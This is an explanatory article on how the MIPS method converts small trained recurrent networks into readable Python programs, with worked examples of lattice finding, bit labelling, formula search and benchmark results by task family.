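The benefit is easiest to see in the task of adding the last five numbers. With normalizers, MIPS produced the chain of five variables shown earlier. Without them, it produced a program with these rules, where x is the new number:

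| Variable | Starting value | Next value |
|---|---|---|
| a | 198 | 190 + c − b |
| b | −11 | 480 + x + b − c − d − e |
| c | −3 | 8 + b − e |
| d | 483 | 472 + e − b − x |
| e | 0 | a + b − e − 187 |

Each step calculates all five new values from the old ones and then outputs 483 − d, using the new d.

The caption in the preprint has the two programs the wrong way round. Liao (2024), in *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, gives the correct labels. (Liao is one of the authors of MIPS, and the work is a master's thesis.)

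Hardly anyone would guess what the untidy program does, but it is correct. We can check this by feeding it a single 1 followed by zeros:

| Step | x | a | b | c | d | e | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 198 | −11 | −3 | 483 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 198 | −10 | −3 | 482 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 197 | −9 | −2 | 482 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 197 | −10 | −2 | 482 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 198 | −10 | −2 | 482 | 0 | 1 |
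| 5 | 0 | 198 | −10 | −2 | 482 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 198 | −11 | −3 | 483 | 0 | 0 |

The 1 counts towards the output for exactly five steps, and then all the variables return to their starting values. Because every rule is affine, the effects of different inputs add up, so the program gives the right sum for any list. It stores the same five numbers as the tidy version but mixes them across its variables.

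Liao says that the Jordan step simplified the update, and that the Toeplitz and de-biasing steps reduced both the number of times x appears and the number of terms in the output. These two programs only partly support that. In the tidy program, x appears once instead of twice and all the constants are gone, but the output has five terms instead of two. Liao also says that quantization allowed all the variables to be whole numbers, but they are whole numbers in the untidy program too.

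The normalizers were not essential for this task. The appendix of successful programs lists the untidy version, with slightly different starting values that lead to the same state after one step. Michaud and colleagues report that MIPS sometimes succeeded only with normalizers, but they do not name the tasks. They also found that a small training penalty on the absolute size of the weights sometimes helped, because it aligned the grid of hidden states with the coordinate axes and made it easier to read as whole numbers.

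## How are hidden states read as bits and integers?

After simplifying the network with the normalizers, MIPS runs examples through it and records the hidden states. In the tasks binary addition and Sum_Last2 (adding the current number to the previous one), the hidden state consists of two numbers, so each recorded state can be plotted as a point in two dimensions.

Michaud and colleagues published both plots. The plot for binary addition shows the four clusters described earlier, at the corners of a parallelogram. For Sum_Last2, the points lie on a regular, slanted grid, which has gaps because not every pair of numbers occurs in the examples. The coordinates are hard to interpret on their own. The inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 99, but in the part of the grid shown, the first hidden number runs from about −50 to −20 and the second from about 70 to 100.

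MIPS uses a Boolean autoencoder to read the clusters as bits and an integer autoencoder to read the grid as whole numbers. An autoencoder is usually a neural network that compresses data into a short code and can rebuild the data from that code. In MIPS, the code is a tuple of bits or whole numbers, and finding it requires no further training.

### Matching clusters to bits

A group of b bits has 2ᵇ possible values, so it corresponds to 2ᵇ clusters. Nothing in the plot indicates which cluster stands for which values. MIPS therefore tries every possible assignment. There are (2ᵇ)! of them, where the exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers up to that one:

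| Bits | Clusters | Assignments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 |

(With four bits, there are more than 20 trillion.) MIPS keeps the assignment that leads to the shortest Python program.

Every assignment gives a correct program as long as the clusters behave consistently, because each cluster has its own label. In the addition network, the clusters correspond to the four possible column totals, 0 to 3. MIPS settled on the digit to output, `a`, and the carry, `b`. With `c` and `d` as the two new digits, the rules are:

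```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
output = a
```

The symbol `^` is Python's XOR. Suppose we swap the labels of the clusters for totals 2 and 3. The carry is still `b`, but `a` is now 1 when the total is 1 or 2, and the rules become:

```
next_a = b+c+d==1 or b+c+d==2
next_b = b+c+d>1
output = a ^ b
```

This program also adds correctly, but it is longer, so MIPS rejects it.

Length doesn't always single out one assignment. For the parity of the last two bits, MIPS returned a program that stores the last bit and the parity of the last two:

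```
next_a = c
next_b = a ^ c
output = b
```

Storing the last two bits themselves would work equally well. The second rule would then be `next_b = a` and the output would be `a ^ b`, so the program would be the same length.

The need for a power of two can also cause trouble. The AND task requires no memory, since each output depends only on the two current bits. What matters is whether they contain no 1s, one 1 or two 1s, so three states would be enough. But the program that MIPS extracted has two bits of memory and uses all four of their values:

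| a | b | Current input bits | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Both 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | One 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | One 1, after a step with both 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Both 1 | 1 |

The two middle states give the same output and lead to the same next states, so the distinction between them is useless. The method probably split one natural cluster in two to get four clusters. The program is still correct, but its rule for `a` is a list of six cases, one of the longest formulas in the collection.

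### Which grids count as the same?

For whole numbers, trying every assignment is out of the question, because a grid can have thousands of points. MIPS uses the geometry of the grid instead. It looks for a matrix A and an offset b such that every hidden state h satisfies

h = Ak + b

where k is a tuple of whole numbers. The columns of A are the basis vectors, the steps that lead from one grid point to its neighbours. If the grid has two dimensions and k is (3, 5), we start at b, take three steps along the first basis vector and five along the second. Because the recorded states are noisy, the equation only has to hold approximately.

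The solution is never unique. We can move the starting point to a neighbouring grid point and subtract 1 from the matching coordinate of every k. We can also choose different basis vectors. For example, (3, 5) and (4, 7) generate all pairs of integers, just as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do.

Area gives a test for this. Two vectors (p, q) and (s, t) span a parallelogram with area pt − qs, ignoring the sign. For (3, 5) and (4, 7), this is 21 − 20 = 1, the same as for the unit square. If the basis vectors are grid steps and span the smallest possible area, every point of the grid gets whole-number coordinates. A larger area would leave out some points, and a smaller one would add points that are not in the real grid. Michaud and colleagues therefore accept a solution if its coordinates are whole numbers and its basis vectors span the same area as the true ones (or the same volume, in higher dimensions).

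The program for Sum_Last2 shows this freedom in practice. We might expect it to store the last two numbers. Instead, it has these rules, with `a` starting at 0 and `b` at 99:

```
next_a = -b + x + 99
next_b = -x + 99
output = a
```

Here `a` is the sum of the last two numbers and `b` is 99 minus the last one. After the inputs 30 and 12, `a` is 42 and `b` is 87. We can recover both inputs from these, because 99 − 87 = 12 and 42 − 12 = 30. The program therefore holds the same information as one that stores 30 and 12. Both use the same grid, but with different axes and a different starting point.

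The offsets in the finished code often look mysterious. The program for a running total starts its variable at 884, subtracts each input from it, and outputs 884 minus the variable. The number 884 is unrelated to the task and is presumably the largest total in the recorded data, chosen so that the smallest stored value is 0. A total of 900 would make the variable −16, and the output would still be correct.

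### Finding the spacing on a line

If the hidden state is a single number, the grid is a row of equally spaced points with some missing. Michaud and colleagues give the example 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3 and 1.5. The largest number that divides all of them without a remainder is 1.5, so this is the spacing. With an offset of 0.2, the points become

1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2

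and we can see that point 3 is missing. An offset of 1.7 with the whole numbers 0, 1, 3 and 4 would be equally good.

Finding the spacing thus means finding a greatest common divisor (GCD). MIPS uses Euclid's algorithm, which divides the larger number by the smaller one, then divides the smaller one by the remainder, and continues until nothing remains. For 55 and 45:

- 55 = 1 × 45 + 10
- 45 = 4 × 10 + 5
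- 10 = 2 × 5 + 0

The last remainder above zero is 5, so the GCD is 5. The method works for decimals too. With 6 and 4.5, the first remainder is 1.5, which divides 4.5 exactly.

The divisor has to be the greatest one because smaller ones also fit. With the same offset of 0.2, a spacing of 0.75 would turn the four points into the whole numbers 2, 4, 8 and 10, but the grid would have twice as many positions as the real one.

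### Finding a slanted grid

In two dimensions, we cannot simply divide one vector by another. The GCD lattice finder gets around this by working with areas, which are ordinary numbers. It makes one recorded point the origin, so the other points become vectors. Take three of them: (3, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 1). Each pair spans a parallelogram:

| Pair | Calculation | Area |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (2, 2) | 3×2 − 1×2 | 4 |
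| (3, 1) and (0, 1) | 3×1 − 1×0 | 3 |
| (2, 2) and (0, 1) | 2×1 − 2×0 | 2 |

The area of any parallelogram with grid points at its corners is a multiple of the smallest cell's area. The GCD of 4, 3 and 2 is 1, so the smallest cell has area 1.

Next, MIPS needs two vectors that span this area. It picks two pairs with a vector in common, here (0, 1), and applies Euclid's algorithm to their areas, 3 and 2. At each step, it does the same to the vectors as to the areas:

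| Areas | Vectors |
|---|---|
| 3 − 1×2 = 1 | (3, 1) − 1×(2, 2) = (1, −1) |
| 2 − 2×1 = 0 | (2, 2) − 2×(1, −1) = (0, 4) |

This works because, when one side of a parallelogram stays fixed, areas add in the same way as the vectors that form the other side. The resulting pair, (1, −1) and (0, 1), spans an area of 1. The leftover vector (0, 4) is four times (0, 1) and adds nothing new, so MIPS discards it.

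The last step makes the basis vectors as short as possible by adding or subtracting whole multiples of one another, which leaves the area they span unchanged. Adding (0, 1) to (1, −1) gives (1, 0), so the basis becomes (1, 0) and (0, 1). MIPS then expresses each recorded point in this basis. It therefore chooses between equivalent integer grids by the length of their basis vectors, whereas for bits it compares the finished programs.

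If the area is still too large after one round, MIPS repeats the procedure with the remaining vectors. The published reason for discarding the leftover vector is that it is a combination of the shared ones, but it need not be a *whole-number* combination. For example, the pairs formed from (1, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 2) span areas of 3, 2 and 2, so the smallest cell again has area 1. If (0, 2) is the shared vector, both areas are 2, and subtracting one of the other two vectors from the other leaves (0, 3) or its opposite, which is one and a half times (0, 2) in length. Discarding it leaves two vectors that span an area of 2, and no whole-number combination of them reaches 1. Choosing a different shared vector avoids the problem, and in a large sample other vectors will usually supply the missing step.

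With three hidden numbers, volumes replace areas, and the idea extends to any number of dimensions. The number of combinations grows quickly with the dimension. A hundred vectors form 4,950 pairs but more than 75 million groups of five. According to Michaud and colleagues, the method still takes surprisingly little computation because a few GCD calculations are usually enough.

### Coping with noise

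Real hidden states are never exactly on the grid, and Euclid's algorithm is very sensitive to small errors. Suppose the true gaps are 6 and 4.5, but the network produces 6.01 and 4.49. The remainders are then 1.52, 1.45, 0.07, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, so the calculated spacing is 0.01 instead of 1.5.

MIPS therefore stops as soon as a remainder is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, it would stop at the remainder 0.07 and return 1.45. This is roughly right, but the error has grown from 0.01 in the gaps to 0.05 in the spacing. Errors build up with every division, so MIPS limits the number of divisions by using only hidden states from a small region, where the points are just a few grid steps apart.

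The right values for both settings depend on the network and aren't known in advance. The researchers try thresholds from 0.001 to 1 and regions containing 0.1% to 100% of the data. Each combination produces a candidate grid, and MIPS selects the one with the smallest description length.

Description length is the amount of information needed to write something down. Tegmark's group had used the idea before. Wu and Tegmark (2018), in *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning*, built a program that learned laws of motion from simulated objects and preferred laws that were short to state and left small errors. If training produced the number 1.4999917, for instance, the program would check whether 3/2 did the job equally well. They counted a real number r, known to a precision of ε, as

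½ log₂(1 + (r/ε)²)

bits. If r is much larger than ε, this is roughly the number of binary digits it takes to write r in units of ε. Halving a large error saves about one bit.

The score in MIPS has the same form, without the factor of ½:

log(1 + |k|²) + log(1 + ((Ak + b − h)/0.0001)²)

The first term measures the size of the whole numbers, and the second measures how far the grid point is from the recorded hidden state. Leaving out the ½ roughly doubles both terms, which doesn't change the ranking.

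A grid that is too coarse has small whole numbers but large errors, while one that is too fine has small errors but large whole numbers. We can see this with the points 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, using logarithms to base 2:

| Spacing | Offset | Whole numbers | Cost of numbers | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 5.6 | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12.1 | 0 | 12.1 |
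| 0.1 | 0 | 17, 32, 62, 77 | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |

The correct spacing scores much better than the alternatives because errors are measured in units of 0.0001. An error of 0.01 therefore takes about as many bits to store as the number 99.

The best candidate may still be a poor grid. In the journal version, Michaud and colleagues add that MIPS accepts a grid only if its reconstruction error is below a threshold. The error is 0 for a perfect grid and 1 when there is no structure. They report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.1 would give the same results.

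### Reading the grid from the weights

If f is affine, MIPS can calculate the grid's basis vectors from the weights, so it does not have to infer the grid from a cloud of points. This method, called the linear lattice finder, is also used when f is close enough to affine.

As before, W is the matrix that multiplies the old hidden state and V the one that multiplies the input. The current input adds Vx to the hidden state. One step later, W has multiplied this contribution once, so it is WVx, and after another step it is W²Vx. Apart from the offset, the hidden state after t steps is therefore

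hₜ = Vxₜ + WVxₜ₋₁ + W²Vxₜ₋₂ + …

The inputs are whole numbers, so each hidden state is a whole-number combination of the vectors V, WV, W²V and so on. These vectors are the candidates for the basis.

Take the network from the Toeplitz example, which adds the last two numbers. Before that simplification, its update was

```
next h1 = h2 + 3x + 7
next h2 = 2x
```

Here V is (3, 2). Multiplying by W moves the second number into first place and puts 0 in second place, so WV is (2, 0) and W²V is (0, 0). The grid has the basis vectors (3, 2) and (2, 0), and its offset is (7, 0). After the inputs 10 and 20, the hidden state is

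20×(3, 2) + 10×(2, 0) + (7, 0) = (87, 40)

and there is only one way to get (87, 40) from these vectors, so we can read off 20 and 10.

In a trained network, W²V would be close to zero rather than exactly zero, so Michaud and colleagues calculate the length of every candidate and choose as many of the longest as the grid has dimensions. Length can't be the only criterion, though. In the task that simulates a spring, each step is a sixth of a turn, so three steps reverse each input's contribution, and every candidate has an opposite of the same length. The two longest candidates would lie on a single line and could not span a plane. MIPS solved this task, so its code presumably skips vectors that lie along the same line as one it has already chosen.

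### How networks store integers and bits

Michaud and colleagues conclude from these grids that networks tend to store n integers linearly in n dimensions. "Linearly" means that each integer has its own direction in the hidden state, and increasing the integer by 1 always moves the state by the same amount along that direction. The directions are usually not at right angles, and there is usually an offset.

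They argue that the grid is slanted because slanted encodings far outnumber tidy ones and do no harm. Training starts from random weights, and two randomly chosen directions are almost never exactly perpendicular. The next layer can undo the slant with a single matrix, so nothing in training pushes the network towards a tidy grid. This fits the earlier finding that a small weight penalty can line the grid up with the axes.

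An integer grid is less surprising in an affine network than in one with a nonlinear update because, as the sum above shows, whole-number inputs to an affine network can only produce whole-number combinations of a few fixed vectors. The search for small networks also matters because it leaves few spare dimensions for storing the same integers less efficiently.

Bits are encoded less regularly than integers. The four clusters of the addition network form a parallelogram, but the clusters in other networks look more random. A network can also encode more bits than it has hidden dimensions. The network for the parity of the last two bits has one hidden number, so its program's two bits come from points along a line. The network for the parity of the last three bits has two hidden numbers, and its program has three bits. Michaud and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that a linear encoding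 is less useful for bits because the next operation, such as XOR, is nonlinear anyway.

Finding a grid does not prove that the network uses it as the program does. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) tested this kind of claim in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* by changing hidden states. They trained RNNs with gates, which control how much of the memory changes at each step, to read between 1 and 20 symbols and then produce the same number. They looked for the part of the hidden state that held the count, copied it from one run into another, and checked whether the network then stopped where the new count required.

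In one version of the task, the input and output symbols were the same. When the researchers allowed only rotations of the hidden state, the swaps often failed in gated recurrent units (GRUs), one type of network. When they also allowed stretching and slanting, over 95% of the swaps succeeded, which supports the idea that numbers can sit in slanted directions. But the networks then matched a program with one counter that goes up and then down as well as they matched a program with two counters that only go up. The single counter is the difference between the two others, so a linear map can turn one description into the other. MIPS has the same problem when it stores a sum and a number instead of two numbers, because the grid alone isn't enough to determine which pair the network "really" uses.

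Grant and colleagues also found that the counts were not fully discrete. In networks trained with different input and output symbols, swaps failed more often when the numbers were large or far apart. If the counts lay on a perfect grid, every swap should work equally well. They note that the networks had more practice with small numbers, which may be part of the reason.

Some networks don't give each stored item its own direction. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30. They then tried to replace individual symbols in the final hidden state, assuming that each position in the sequence had its own set of directions. This worked every time in networks with 1,024 hidden numbers but never in those with 48 or 64, even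 though these repeated 95% and 97% of the sequences correctly.

The small networks stored every position in the same directions but at different scales, much as the digits of 0.372 share one number but have different place values. The researchers call these "onion representations" because the larger layers must be removed to reach the smaller ones. Replacing symbols at the right scale succeeded 83% of the time with 48 hidden numbers and 87% with 64. This is a difficulty for MIPS, which searches for the smallest network that works. However, the different scales in the GRUs came from their gates gradually closing, and the networks MIPS uses have no gates.

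A network can also represent numbers in a shape that does not fit a grid. According to Liao, networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, tend to arrange the numbers in a circle. Seven equally spaced points on a circle, for example, do not fit on any flat grid, even a slanted or stretched one.

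## How do the tables become Python code?

Once every hidden state has a label made of bits or whole numbers, MIPS can write the update function f and the readout function g as lookup tables. Each recorded step adds a row to both tables. The row for f contains the old label, the input and the new label, and the row for g contains the new label and the output. MIPS then looks for a separate formula for each variable in the label.

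In binary addition, the label consists of the output digit `a` and the carry `b`, and the input consists of the new digits `c` and `d`. Four bits have 16 combinations, so the full table for f has 16 rows. But the old output digit has no influence on later columns, and the rows for `a` = 0 and `a` = 1 agree. Eight rows remain:

| Carry `b` | `c` | `d` | Next `a` (digit) | Next `b` (carry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
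| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table for g is trivial here, because the output always equals the new `a`.

### Formulas for bits

For a table of bits, MIPS writes down several correct formulas and keeps the shortest. One of them lists every row in which the result is 1, a format known as disjunctive normal form. For the next carry, it looks like this:

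```
(not b and c and d) or (b and not c and d) or
(b and c and not d) or (b and c and d)
```

Such a list is always possible, but it only restates the table. MIPS can find a shorter rule if the order of the inputs doesn't matter, because then the result depends only on how many of them are 1. The next carry is 1 when the three bits add up to 2 or 3, so the rule becomes `b+c+d>1`, which has 7 characters instead of 84.

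Only 16 of the 256 possible tables with three input bits give the same output when the inputs are reordered. Addition uses two of them, since the next digit also depends only on the sum of the inputs and is 1 when that sum is 1 or 3.

Michaud and colleagues describe only these two kinds of formula, which would make the rule for the digit `b+c+d==1 or b+c+d==3`. The program contains the shorter `b ^ c ^ d`, so their code must also check for XOR. It apparently doesn't check for the opposite of XOR, because the program that tracks whether the number of zeros so far is odd uses `a+b==0 or a+b==2`, where a person would write `a == b`.

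Without symmetry, only the list of cases is left. One task multiplies two bits at each step and tracks whether the running total of the products is odd. A short rule for this is `a ^ (b and c)`, but swapping `a` and `b` changes the result, so MIPS listed the four cases in which the next `a` is 1:

| Old `a` | `b` | `c` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the code, each row is a bracketed expression such as `(not a and b and c)`. The rule is correct, but it takes some work to see the multiplication in it.

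### Formulas for whole numbers

Tables of whole numbers can be enormous, and the recorded data usually fill only part of them. If the function is affine, this hardly matters. For the sum of the last two numbers, MIPS needs the three factors and the constant in

next a = p·a + q·b + r·x + s

and four suitable rows are enough to determine them. MIPS fits the formula to the data by ordinary linear regression, rounds the results to whole numbers, and tidies up terms multiplied by 0 or 1. Here p = 0, q = −1, r = 1 and s = 99, so the rule is `-b+x+99`.

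Rounding is safe if the integer autoencoder has found the right grid. Increasing one variable by 1 moves the hidden state one step along the grid. Under an affine update, that step always shifts the next hidden state by the same vector. This shift must also lead from one grid point to another, so each variable changes by a whole number.

This is true even if the network's weights are not whole numbers. In the spring task, the update rotates the hidden state by a sixth of a turn, which uses factors of 0.5 and 0.866. The same rotation maps a grid of equilateral triangles onto itself, so in that grid's coordinates the factors are only 1, 0 and −1.

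If the function is not affine, MIPS tries out formulas by brute force. The solver comes from AI Feynman, an earlier symbolic regression program from Tegmark's group. It can combine variables and constants with ten operations:

| Symbol | Operation |
|---|---|
| `>` | Add 1 |
| `<` | Subtract 1 |
| `~` | Change the sign |
| `A` | Take the absolute value |
| `D` | Return 1 if the number is 0, and 0 otherwise |
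| `H` | Not defined in the paper, but presumably a step from 0 to 1 as the number becomes positive |
| `+`, `-`, `*` | Add, subtract or multiply two numbers |
| `%` | Take the remainder after dividing one number by another |

The solver writes formulas in reverse Polish notation, which puts each operation after the numbers it applies to. For example, |a| − c becomes `aAc-`. With a = −5 and c = 2, `A` turns −5 into 5, and `-` then subtracts 2 to get 3. This notation needs no brackets, so every formula is a simple string of symbols.

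It also makes the search easy to organize. In a pattern, 0 stands for a variable or constant, 1 for an operation on one number, and 2 for an operation on two, so `aAc-` has the pattern 0102. The pattern 002 is valid, but 02 is not, because the operation lacks a second number. MIPS goes through all valid patterns of up to six symbols and fills each one in every possible way.

There are only 38 such patterns. With three variables and no constants, they produce 140,997 formulas, which a computer can test quickly. Patterns of seven symbols would add another 1.3 million, and each further symbol makes the search roughly ten times larger.

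MIPS tests each formula on 100 data points and stops at the first one that gets them all right. A formula that is wrong in 1% of cases has about a 37% chance of passing this test if the points are chosen at random. The final check of the whole program should expose such a mistake, but the search has already ended by then.

If the search finds no formula within its computing limit, MIPS inserts the formula `a`, which copies the first variable. The resulting program runs but gives wrong answers.

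In the published programs, the formulas that required this search are very short:

| Task | Formula in Python | Reverse Polish notation |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of the current number | `abs(b)` | `bA` |
| Absolute difference of the last two numbers | `abs(b-a)` | `ba-A` |
| 1 if the last two numbers are equal | `delta(c-b)` | `cb-D` |
| Running total modulo 3 | `(b+a)%3` | `ba+3%` |

Python has no built-in `delta` function, so the third program can't run until one is defined. The journal's table also lists this search as the method that solved the task of finding the difference between the last two numbers, whose program contains the rule `-a-b+x+498`. That can't be right, because the rule's four terms and the three operations joining them already make seven symbols. The rule is affine, so linear regression must have found it.

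### The generated adder

MIPS inserts the finished formulas into a ready-made loop. For binary addition, the result is the following program (the comments are not part of the original):

```
def f(s,t):
    a = 0; b = 0             # output digit and carry
    ys = []                  # list of outputs
    for i in range(10):
        c = s[i]; d = t[i]   # next digit of each number
        next_a = b ^ c ^ d   # new output digit
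        next_b = b+c+d>1     # new carry
        a = next_a; b = next_b   # replace the old values
        y = a                # digit of the sum
        ys.append(y)
    return ys
```

The loop follows the network's two equations. The lines for `next_a` and `next_b` replace f, and `y = a` replaces g. The starting values are the label of the all-zero hidden state.

The variable `b` is the carry. It starts at 0, becomes 1 whenever a column contains at least two 1s, and is used to calculate the next digit. Its value is `True` or `False`, which Python treats as 1 and 0 in arithmetic. Engineers call this method a ripple-carry adder because a carry can travel through one column after another. Michaud and colleagues proved that the program adds correctly.

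The temporary names `next_a` and `next_b` ensure that both rules use the old carry. If the program updated `b` first, it would calculate `a` from the new carry. For 1 + 1 in the first column, `b` would become 1 and the digit would be 1 XOR 1 XOR 1 = 1 instead of 0.

A person writing this program would probably leave out `a`, because no update rule uses it and the program could output each digit as soon as it calculates it. The converted program includes `a` because the output of this kind of network depends only on the hidden state, so the network has to store each digit there before returning it.

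### Where the 99s come from

The program for the sum of the last two numbers has the rules `-b+x+99` for the next `a` and `-x+99` for the next `b`, and it outputs `a`. For the inputs 5, 7 and 3, it should return 5, 12 and 10:

| Step | `x` | `a` | `b` | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 99 | – |
| 1 | 5 | −99 + 5 + 99 = 5 | 99 − 5 = 94 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | −94 + 7 + 99 = 12 | 99 − 7 = 92 | 12 |
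| 3 | 3 | −92 + 3 + 99 = 10 | 99 − 3 = 96 | 10 |

At each step, `b` is 99 minus the latest input. If we write p for the previous input and replace `b` with 99 − p, the first rule becomes −(99 − p) + x + 99, which simplifies to p + x. This also explains the starting value of 99, which treats the previous input as 0 at the first step.

MIPS happened to use a grid coordinate that falls as the input rises and never goes below 0. The inputs run from 0 to 99, so the offset is 99.

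Two other programs support this explanation. Both return the previous element of a list, but one works with numbers from 0 to 99 and the other with bits. Their rules are identical except that every 99 in the first program is a 1 in the second.

### A spring without a velocity

In the spring task, the input pushes an object attached to a spring, and the output is the object's position. Write xₜ for the input at step t, yₜ for the position and vₜ for the velocity. The textbook calculation is

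force = xₜ − yₜ₋₁

vₜ = vₜ₋₁ + force

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

The farther the object has moved, the harder the spring pulls it back. A person would naturally store the position and the velocity. The program from MIPS starts with `a` = 64 and `b` = 57, and has these rules:

```
next_a = a+b-x-57
next_b = -a+121
y = -a+64
```

The last line shows that `a` is 64 minus the current position. Because `b` is 121 minus the old `a`, it equals 57 plus the previous position. Inserting both into the first rule gives

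64 − yₜ = (64 − yₜ₋₁) + (57 + yₜ₋₂) − xₜ − 57

which simplifies to

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

The textbook calculation leads to the same equation. The old velocity is the last change in position, yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂. The new position is therefore

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + (yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂) + (xₜ − yₜ₋₁)

and two of the yₜ₋₁ terms cancel. We can also compare the two calculations after a single push of 1:

| Step | Input | Velocity | Position | `a` | `b` |
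|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 | 64 | 57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 63 | 57 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 63 | 58 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 64 | 58 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 65 | 57 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 65 | 56 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 64 | 56 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 63 | 57 |

In every row, 64 − `a` is the position. The object swings back and forth, and after six steps the cycle starts again.

The program stores two successive positions instead of the velocity, which one can calculate as 121 − `a` − `b`. Physics simulations often do the same, in a method called Verlet integration, but someone who knew only the textbook equations would have trouble recognizing a spring in these three lines.

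MIPS also solved two related tasks, one with a freely moving object and one with gravity. Working backwards from the programs in the same way shows that each uses a different pair of variables:

| Task | `a` | `b` |
|---|---|---|
| Free object | 82 − velocity | 393 + previous position |
| Gravity | 72 − velocity | 513 + position |
| Spring | 64 − position | 57 + previous position |

All three pairs contain enough information to continue the motion. MIPS has no reason to prefer the pair that a physicist would choose.

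### How readable is the code?

Liao describes the output of MIPS as "human-readable python". This is fair for the adder, but less so for the program that computes AND. The task is to return 1 whenever both current bits are 1, so a person would write `y = c and d` and store nothing. The program from MIPS has two stored bits, and its rule for the next `a` lists six cases in which the result is 1:

| Old `a` | Old `b` | `c` | `d` |
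|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The code includes every table row in full, starting with `not a and not b and c and d`. The next value of `b` is `c+d==0 or c+d==2`, and the output is `a+b>1`.

We can simplify this by hand. Four of the six cases require `c` and `d` to be 1 and together cover every combination of `a` and `b`, so they reduce to `c and d`. The other two cases require exactly one of `c` and `d` to be 1. They can be ruled out because the output is 1 only if the new `b` is 1, which requires `c` and `d` to be equal. The program therefore reduces to `c and d`, and the stored bits have no effect on the output.

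Changing the labels could not remove the useless distinction between two of the four clusters, so at least one rule has to track it. MIPS could have avoided this by merging equivalent states before labelling them, as older extraction methods do. Standard methods for simplifying logical formulas would also have shortened the list of cases.

Unnecessary constants are more common than unnecessary variables. Nineteen of the 32 successful programs contain offsets that cancel out, like the 99s above. The normalizers can remove some of this clutter, as they did for the sum of the last five numbers, but many of the published programs still have it.

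Even the untidy programs are much easier to analyse than the networks. The programs' rules are exact, so we can substitute one into another and cancel terms, as with the spring. With network weights such as 0.997 and 0.002, we would first have to decide which differences matter.

The variable names in the programs still don't indicate what the variables mean, because MIPS assigns them in alphabetical order. Michaud and colleagues identified `b` in the adder as the carry, which was easy because they already knew how addition works. For an unfamiliar algorithm, the reader would have to work out each variable's meaning from the rules alone.

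## Which tasks were solved, and how did a language model compare?

Michaud and colleagues wrote the 62 benchmark tasks by hand. Each task is to turn one or two lists of 10 or 20 numbers into a new list. Because the network returns an output after every input, many tasks require a running answer, such as the largest number so far.

Binary division by 3 shows how such a task works. The digits of the number arrive from the left, and each step should return one digit of the quotient. The solver has to remember the remainder. At each step, it doubles the remainder and adds the next digit. If the result is at least 3, it outputs 1 and subtracts 3, and otherwise it outputs 0. For 67, or 1000011:

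| Next digit | Doubled remainder plus digit | Output | New remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The outputs 0010110 are 22 in binary, and the final remainder of 1 is not part of the output. The program needs only one variable with three possible values, but MIPS did not find it.

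### How the selection affects the score

The researchers looked for varied tasks that an RNN could solve in principle. They favoured tasks involving majorities, minimums, maximums and absolute values, which they expected their networks to learn easily. If several tasks were very similar, they kept at most six. They also discarded every task for which training did not produce a network with 100% accuracy.

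The score of 32 out of 62 measures how often MIPS could extract a program from a network that already worked. The chance of getting from a new set of examples to a program is lower, because training can fail too. We can't calculate that chance, since Michaud and colleagues don't report how many tasks they discarded.

Only a program with 100% accuracy counts, so one with a single wrong table entry scores the same as one that is wrong everywhere. The researchers say that many of the failures "failed only just barely".

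The limit of six also influences the score. Four groups reached it:

- sums of the last 2 to 7 numbers
- the current number and the numbers 1 to 5 steps back
- addition in bases 2 to 7
- running totals modulo 3 to 8

MIPS solved all 12 tasks in the first two groups, 2 of the 12 in the others, and 18 of the remaining 38. The same method would have scored much better on a set of tasks with more sums and fewer number bases, so the results for each family are more informative than the total.

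### Results by family

| Family | Tasks | Solved | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all numbers so far, or of the last 2 to 7 | 7 | 7 | – |
| Current number, earlier numbers, shifted bits | 7 | 7 | – |
| Difference between the last two numbers | 1 | 1 | – |
| Moving objects | 4 | 3 | Object in a magnetic field |
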